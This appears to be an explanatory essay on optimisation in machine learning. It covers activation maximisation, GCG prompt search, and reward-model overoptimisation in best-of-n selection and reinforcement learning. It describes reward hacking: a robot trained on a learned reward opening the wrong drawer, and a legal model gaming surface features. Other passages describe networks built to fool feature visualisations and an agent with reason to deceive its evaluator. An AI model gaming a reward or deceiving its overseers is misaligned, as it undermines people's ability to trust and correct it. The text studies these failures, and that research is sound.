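The most reproducible type of autoencoder reconstructs the activity least accurately, so choosing one by stability alone could leave out real structure. But stability and accuracy don't always conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much of the variation.

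Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced hardly any stable features, yet automatic explanations could still score well. A plausible description of a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model learned it.

### Shared attributes with different weights

Sparse features may explain why models agree on neighbours more than on distances. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, assume that every object has a few attributes and that a model represents the object roughly as a weighted sum of directions, one per attribute. All models share the same attributes, but each model has its own directions and weights.

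If the directions are nearly at right angles, the similarity of two objects depends mainly on the attributes they share. Suppose salmon and trout share five attributes, and salmon and oak share one. Two models can give these attributes moderately different weights and still both place salmon nearer to trout than to oak, although the distances differ.

If this account is right, sparse features should agree more closely across models than the original activity does. Bangachev and colleagues found that they often do. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if models represent rare words less precisely. Both findings fit the account, but neither shows that the attributes are the concepts a person would name.

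### What counts as the same

Some standards for calling two representations the same are stricter than others. If two representations differ only by a rotation, the distances between their points are the same, so each point also has the same nearest neighbours. But two representations can have the same nearest neighbours and different distances. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 10.

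*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on different kinds of data can learn the same representation up to a rotation. (A JEPA is a network that learns by predicting one representation from another.) The theorem assumes that both kinds of data show the same world and that the training pairs relate the same states of it. Next-word prediction doesn't fit these assumptions well, which may be one reason why the representations of language models only partly match those of vision models.

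A concept direction found in one network can be reused in another if their representations differ only by a rotation, because that rotation maps every direction in the first to its match in the second. If the networks agree only on which inputs are close together, there may be no single mapping that works for every direction. An unstable feature from a sparse autoencoder may not reappear when a second autoencoder is trained on the same network, though the subspace around it probably will.

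Two networks can use the same algorithm without sharing nearest neighbours. On the 12-hour circle with frequency 1, the nearest neighbours of 8 are 7 and 9. With frequency 5, they are 1 and 3. If one network used the first circle and another used the second, both could add by the same procedure and get every sum right, but their mutual nearest-neighbour score for k = 2 would be zero. Networks with identical output can also differ in internal structure, as in the case of the two networks that draw the same skull.

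## Searching for the input that best fits a learned concept

Activation maximisation, the search over inputs from the first section, climbs the gradient of a concept score f while the weights stay fixed:

x ← x + η∇ₓf(x)

Like training, the search for the best-fitting input can get stuck at a local optimum. A problem specific to the search is that even the input with the highest possible score can be a poor example of the concept.

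### The highest score and the typical example

The simplest concept score is linear, s(x) = w · x. Its gradient is w everywhere, so every step of gradient ascent with step size η raises the score by η‖w‖². Doubling any input with a positive score doubles the score, so the score has no maximum and the search never ends.

A limit on the length of the input, ‖x‖ ≤ R, gives the search an end point. The score equals ‖w‖‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and x, so it is largest when x has the full length and points along w:

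x* = R·w/‖w‖, with s(x*) = R‖w‖

The best input is therefore w itself, apart from its length. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best input sets every pixel to its maximum or minimum value, depending on the sign of its weight.

Typical examples of a concept can look nothing like w. Suppose each input has 1,000 numbers. Examples of the concept vary around (2, 0, …, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and all other inputs vary likewise around (−2, 0, …, 0). Only the first number separates the two groups, so the best direction is w = (1, 0, …, 0). A typical example scores about 2 and has a length of about 32, nearly all of it from the other 999 numbers. If inputs are limited to a length of 32, the highest-scoring one is (32, 0, …, 0). It scores 30 standard deviations above the average example and has none of the variation that real examples have.

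The learned direction is sound here. The score measures how strongly an input counts as evidence for the concept, not how closely it resembles real examples.

Learned directions also contain errors. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on the internal activity of an image network. For each kind, they then trained a second probe to recognise the first probe's false positives, such as pictures without horses that the "horse" probe had mistaken for horse pictures. Although their training data contained no examples of the original concept, the second probes recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the first and second probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

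An ordinary probe may rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept, such as a field around a horse. If the probe's direction gives the horse a weight of 0.6 and the field 0.8, the input with the highest score contains more field than horse. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a 2018 recommendation to look at inputs with a range of scores, not only the most extreme ones.

### Activation maximisation in image networks

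Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009. The method starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Researchers call the resulting images feature visualisations.

Without further constraints, the search usually ends with a picture that still looks like noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) attributes this to gradients with large components at high frequencies, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next. The number of pixels makes the problem worse. Suppose a unit's response is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with weights of +0.01 and −0.01 in an irregular pattern. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight raises the response by 10, whereas random changes of the same size typically alter it by about 0.1. A faint texture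 that means nothing to a person can therefore affect the response more than everything visible in the picture. Attackers use the same kind of search to find small changes that make a network misclassify a photograph.

Researchers add regularisers to steer the search towards more natural pictures. One such regulariser subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. A row that alternates between black and white incurs the maximum penalty at every pixel, while a row that changes gradually from black to white over 100 pixels incurs a hundredth of that at each pixel.

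Another option is to shift, scale or rotate the picture slightly at random before each step. Suppose the weights along a row of pixels are 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on. If half the steps shift the picture by one pixel, the average weight is 2 everywhere, so an alternating pattern no longer has an advantage.

A third approach describes the picture as a sum of waves and adjusts their strengths instead of the pixels. This change can't suppress the noise by itself, although Zhu and Cangelosi credit it with doing so. The transformation from pixels to waves only rotates and rescales the space of pictures, so gradient ascent with the same step size for all waves follows the same path as before. The change helps if fine waves also get a smaller scale. For example, if a fine wave has strength 0.1z and the search adjusts z, that wave grows 100 times more slowly than one with strength z. As with the squared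 weights in an earlier section, the solution that the search tends to find depends on how one writes the variables.

Zhu and Cangelosi combined waves with random transformations and ran 1,000 optimization steps for each unit in four image networks. For the ladybird class, all four networks produced red and black spots. MobileNet, a small network, tended to repeat the insect several times, while a Vision Transformer gave a more diffuse pattern without clear outlines. In MobileNet, early layers produced edges and textures, middle layers produced honeycombs and spirals, and later layers produced shapes like fur and eyes.

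These pictures are informative, but they look natural partly because of the regularisers. A 2023 method fixes the strengths of all the waves that make up the image at values typical of photographs and adjusts only their positions. The overall balance of coarse and fine detail therefore comes from the photographs, regardless of what the unit responds to.

### Three tests of reliability

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether such pictures explain how a network processes ordinary photographs. They began by building networks that produce misleading visualisations on purpose. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. Three more units combine these signals:

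B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

When the constant k is large, B is off for every photograph, so unit A equals F and responds to feathers. C is off for synthetic pictures, so A equals D and responds to doughnuts. Activation maximisation starts from noise and passes only through synthetic pictures, so it produces a picture of a doughnut even though A detects feathers in photographs.

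Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image network. Its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier E was right 99.5% of the time. A variation of the circuit made the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

The researchers also fooled the method without using a classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units that stay off until the original unit's activity exceeds the highest value seen for a photograph. The added units then largely determined the search's result. All 512 units in one layer of another network gave nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

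Both tricks require altering the network, so a comparison of processing paths in an unaltered network is more relevant to ordinary use. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. In a poster on the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues report that Inception-V1 processed the visualisations very differently from photographs throughout the first two thirds of its layers. So the visualisations may show something that activates the unit, but not how photographs usually activate it.

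In a final, theoretical test, Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum is not enough to predict its other values without already knowing a lot about the function. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, x and x¹⁰ both reach their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 their values are 0.5 and about 0.001. They recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

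### Prompts that activate a language-model feature

In a language model, the search is for a text that activates a chosen direction, often a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be moved slightly along a gradient. Checking every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁵⁴ prompts of ten tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) computes gradients as if tokens could be blended, uses them to shortlist replacements, tries some of them and keeps the best.

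In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) compared four search methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They found that GCG's slopes were a poor guide to which token replacements would help. The largest improvements came disproportionately from the tokens that the slopes ranked highest, but smaller improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranking. This is unsurprising, because replacing a token is too large a change for a slope to describe well.

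GCG also often got stuck in local optima. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated the search from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by about 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of texts. Their method keeps several separate groups of prompts so that one early success doesn't displace the others. For 70.4% of the features, it found a prompt that activated the feature more strongly than GCG's did.

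Three raters, including one of the researchers, then judged how well the prompts for 60 features revealed what each feature meant. Most of the GCG prompts look like gibberish, with mixed languages and fragments of words, but the raters could interpret the overwhelming majority of those that activated a feature more strongly than any text in the collection. Prompts that activated a feature weakly were harder to interpret. Penalizing unnatural text during the GCG search did not make the prompts clearer, and large penalties made the search less successful.

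Stronger optimisation therefore helped here, unlike in the unconstrained search over pixels. One possible reason is that a prompt can't change by many tiny amounts at once. Another is that these features often respond to narrow patterns, such as a particular word, so a search that finds the pattern is unlikely to go wrong. However, the ratings measured whether the pattern was recognisable, not whether the prompt was typical text.

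### Choosing the response with the highest learned reward

A reward model is a network that gives a response a score for how good it is. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The simplest way to search for a high-scoring response is best-of-n selection, which has a language model write n responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. This method searches over the reward model's inputs without needing a gradient.

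The reward model is a proxy for what people want, so its score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a reward model of 6 billion weights standing in for human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learned from most of those labels. The average gold score under best-of-n selection followed the curve

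R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selection shifts the distribution of responses. For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues calculate it as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The curve below uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Responses n | KL | d | Gold score R |
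|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The decline after that is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. With these values, it would take about 200 billion responses per question to lose the whole gain.

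Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, so the good fit isn't just the result of choosing a curve after seeing all the data. More training data and larger proxies gave better gold scores. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy score, also made the gold score rise and then fall, following the formula d(α − β ln d). The main weakness is that the gold score comes from another learned model, so the experiment can't detect errors that this model shares with the proxies.

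### An exact example of the rise and fall

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A system can produce only five outputs:

| Output | Chance per sample | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

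The proxy ranks a, b and c correctly, and these make up 96% of the samples. Its serious errors concern only d and e. Best-of-n selection returns c if no sample is d or e and at least one is c. For n = 8 the probability of this is 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or 55%. The same calculation for the other outputs gives these averages:

| n | Most frequent choice | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.30 | 0.31 |
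| 8 | c | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 32 | d | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 100 | d | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | e | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The true reward peaks at n = 8. By n = 100 it is lower than with no selection, although the proxy score has risen throughout.

The location of the errors matters as much as their size. Wahi also tries a proxy that gives its highest score, 0.90, to the worthless but common output *a*. The true reward then falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with only two samples. Limiting the amount of optimisation therefore helps against rare errors but not common ones. Wahi invented the numbers to show what can happen, so the example is not evidence of how often it does.

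### Which errors cause a decline

Whether the true reward declines depends mainly on the proxy's errors at the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that with n = 64, about half the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model can do well on a standard accuracy test and still be unreliable in that range.

For a bounded true reward, Gui and colleagues calculate what happens as n grows without limit:

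| Error in the score | True reward of the selected response |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, independent of the true reward | keeps rising to the highest possible value |
| Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink more slowly | rises to a plateau |
| Heavy tails, with occasional enormous errors | returns to the average of a random choice |
| Normal distribution, with the widest spread for bad responses | can fall below a random choice |

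If the errors have heavy tails, an enormous score is by far most likely to come from an enormous error, so it gives almost no information about the true reward. If the errors are independent and normal, part of each extra point of score still comes from the true reward.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a case with only right and wrong answers, each with normally distributed scores. Right answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong answers have the wider spread, σ_w > σ_c. Selection helps at first. The highest-scoring wrong answer then catches up with the highest-scoring right answer at roughly

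n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the spreads are 1 and 1.5, and about 270,000 when they are 1 and 1.2. A modest change in the spread of the wrong answers' scores can therefore make the difference between the problem appearing almost immediately and never appearing in practice.

Gui and colleagues also examined real responses and found few declines. They tested 65 combinations of tasks and reward models with 32 responses per question, and the only failures among the highest scores occurred in code generation. In a test on mathematics problems, a reward model scored up to 256 answers without access to the questions. Correctness peaked at 4 answers and was six percentage points lower at 256. With the questions included, there was no statistically clear decline. These results make overoptimisation look less common than the theory alone might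 suggest, but 32 responses are too few to reveal an error that affects one response in a thousand.

The amount of training data limits how much optimisation is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. In their simplified model, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. If the true rewards are normally distributed, the best of 2M responses is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. Increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles ln M and so raises the possible gain by about 41%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, formulas of this type explained 97–99% of the variation. A developer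 who increases K much faster than ln M therefore gains little and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A high score can also hide a growing problem even when the true measure of success is rising. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a network that scores camera images of the robot at work. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and a different one in 14.1%.

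Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied the correct reward instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by a statistically insignificant 1.6. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the correct reward.

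Overall, Robometer would score a random success higher than a random failure about 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the reward r while limiting the KL divergence from the original behaviour. The ideal result changes the probability p of each outcome to

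q ∝ p · exp(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the limit. Take the starting rates above and suppose that r/β is 1.2 for both kinds of opened drawer and 0.2 for everything else. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25%, both at the expense of attempts that achieved little. A wrong outcome doesn't need the highest score to become more common. It only has to score better than the outcomes it replaces.

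Luo and colleagues also tested this explanation on a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube. Before training, they used it to predict which of three layouts would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. The rate of wrong stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not rise in the other two. They also remedied the drawer problem by scoring each attempt on images in which all the objects not named in the instruction had been put back in their original positions.

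Training sometimes raises the proxy reward while barely changing the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a legal reasoning model trained with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. It reports that the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

### Unforeseen maxima

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, uses the term "unforeseen maximum" for a solution that scores higher than anything the designer had in mind. In his example, someone tells an AI system to produce smiles and expects it to make people happy. A powerful enough system could instead score far higher by turning all the matter it can reach into microscopic smiley faces. The designer never considered this option, so testing the score on familiar ones would not have revealed the problem. He concludes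 that a goal that works well for a weak system may fail for a more capable one that can search more options.

Wahi's example has this structure. A designer who looked at 100 samples would have a 61% chance of never seeing output e, yet a long enough search almost always returns it. The pictures produced by unconstrained activation maximisation are also unforeseen maxima.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the argument mathematically, for a system that chooses among a vast number of outcomes using a proxy for what its designer wants. It finds that if such a system is sufficiently capable, it ends in catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences. The proxy can still be useful under weaker optimisation.

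But a strong search doesn't have to end badly. If the score's errors are independent and normally distributed, more selection always helps. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result for a simple model, in which more samples keep improving the answer if the learned reward is close enough to the true one. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the kind of errors a score has in unfamiliar regions. The experiments on reward models show that harmful errors exist but are far from universal within the range tested. None of the declines was close to catastrophic, although the systems had few options compared with the one Yudkowsky imagines.

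### The argument from faces

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, questioned the claim that small errors in learned values would be disastrous in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She compared values to human faces. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture look like a face, and a face without a nose would be badly wrong, yet networks that learn from photographs generate convincing faces, with noses. A network might likewise learn human values well enough from examples.

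There is clear evidence that neural networks can learn complicated concepts that nobody has defined, and their errors on ordinary examples can be small.

Critics reply that an image generator produces a typical face, whereas a system that maximises a learned score looks for the most extreme one. The picture that a face detector scores highest may not look like a face. Activation maximisation supports this, since an unconstrained search tends to produce noise that strongly activates a unit. Good regularisers make the result look more natural, but it may still be a collection of repeated parts, like MobileNet's ladybirds.

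A typical face and an extreme one differ even if the network has learned the concept perfectly. In the earlier example with 1,000 numbers, drawing at random from the correct distribution gives an ordinary example with a score of around 2, while maximising the correct score gives the strange input with a score of 32. Choosing the most probable input gives the exact average, (2, 0, …, 0), which isn't typical either. For pictures of faces, it would be a blurred composite.

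So good samples don't show that a learned score is safe to maximise. This matters only if something searches hard for a high score, and a system that imitates good behaviour, as an image generator imitates photographs, doesn't search this way. Selection can also be mild. In Wahi's example, choosing the best of eight outputs was much better than choosing one at random.

### Do trained agents maximise a learned score?

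Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that designers should avoid building agents that search for whatever a learned evaluator rates most highly. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he contrasts a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about getting a good evaluation from his mother. The second child has a reason to look for ways to deceive her, so her judgement would have to withstand every trick he could find. The first has no such reason, even if his idea of hard work is imperfect. On this view, an agent with an imperfect concept of kindness could act on it without searching for the situation that activates the concept most strongly.

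Turner also argues that training with a reward doesn't automatically produce an agent that pursues the reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how the weights change, and the resulting agent may pursue something else. The earlier sections support a weaker version of this claim, since gradient descent often stops short of the best weights, and the loss doesn't determine which of several equally good solutions it reaches. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy the objective it was trained on.

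However, training can exploit errors in a score even if the agent doesn't seek a high score. The results of Luo and colleagues don't depend on whether the robot's network represents Robometer's score. Training made certain movements more frequent because they had scored well, and some of those movements opened the wrong drawer. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under reinforcement learning for the same general reason. Turner's distinction therefore removes one source of danger, the agent's own search for errors in an evaluator, but not the search that training carries out.

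Some systems explicitly search for a high learned score. Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, does so by design, whatever the objective of the language model that writes them. Gui and colleagues describe it as the default way to improve responses without retraining. The critics' point about the highest-scoring face applies directly to such systems, and the practical question is how large n can safely be.

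The hardest case is an agent that makes plans and compares them using its own learned values. If it considers enough plans, choosing the one it rates highest could expose errors in its values, much as best-of-n selection with a large n exposes errors in a reward model. Turner answers that a capable agent wouldn't search plans indiscriminately, because it could foresee that such a search might turn up bad plans that it would rate highly. The experiments with reward models can't test this answer, because best-of-n selection always takes the highest-scoring output and has no mechanism for checking whether the score is wrong.
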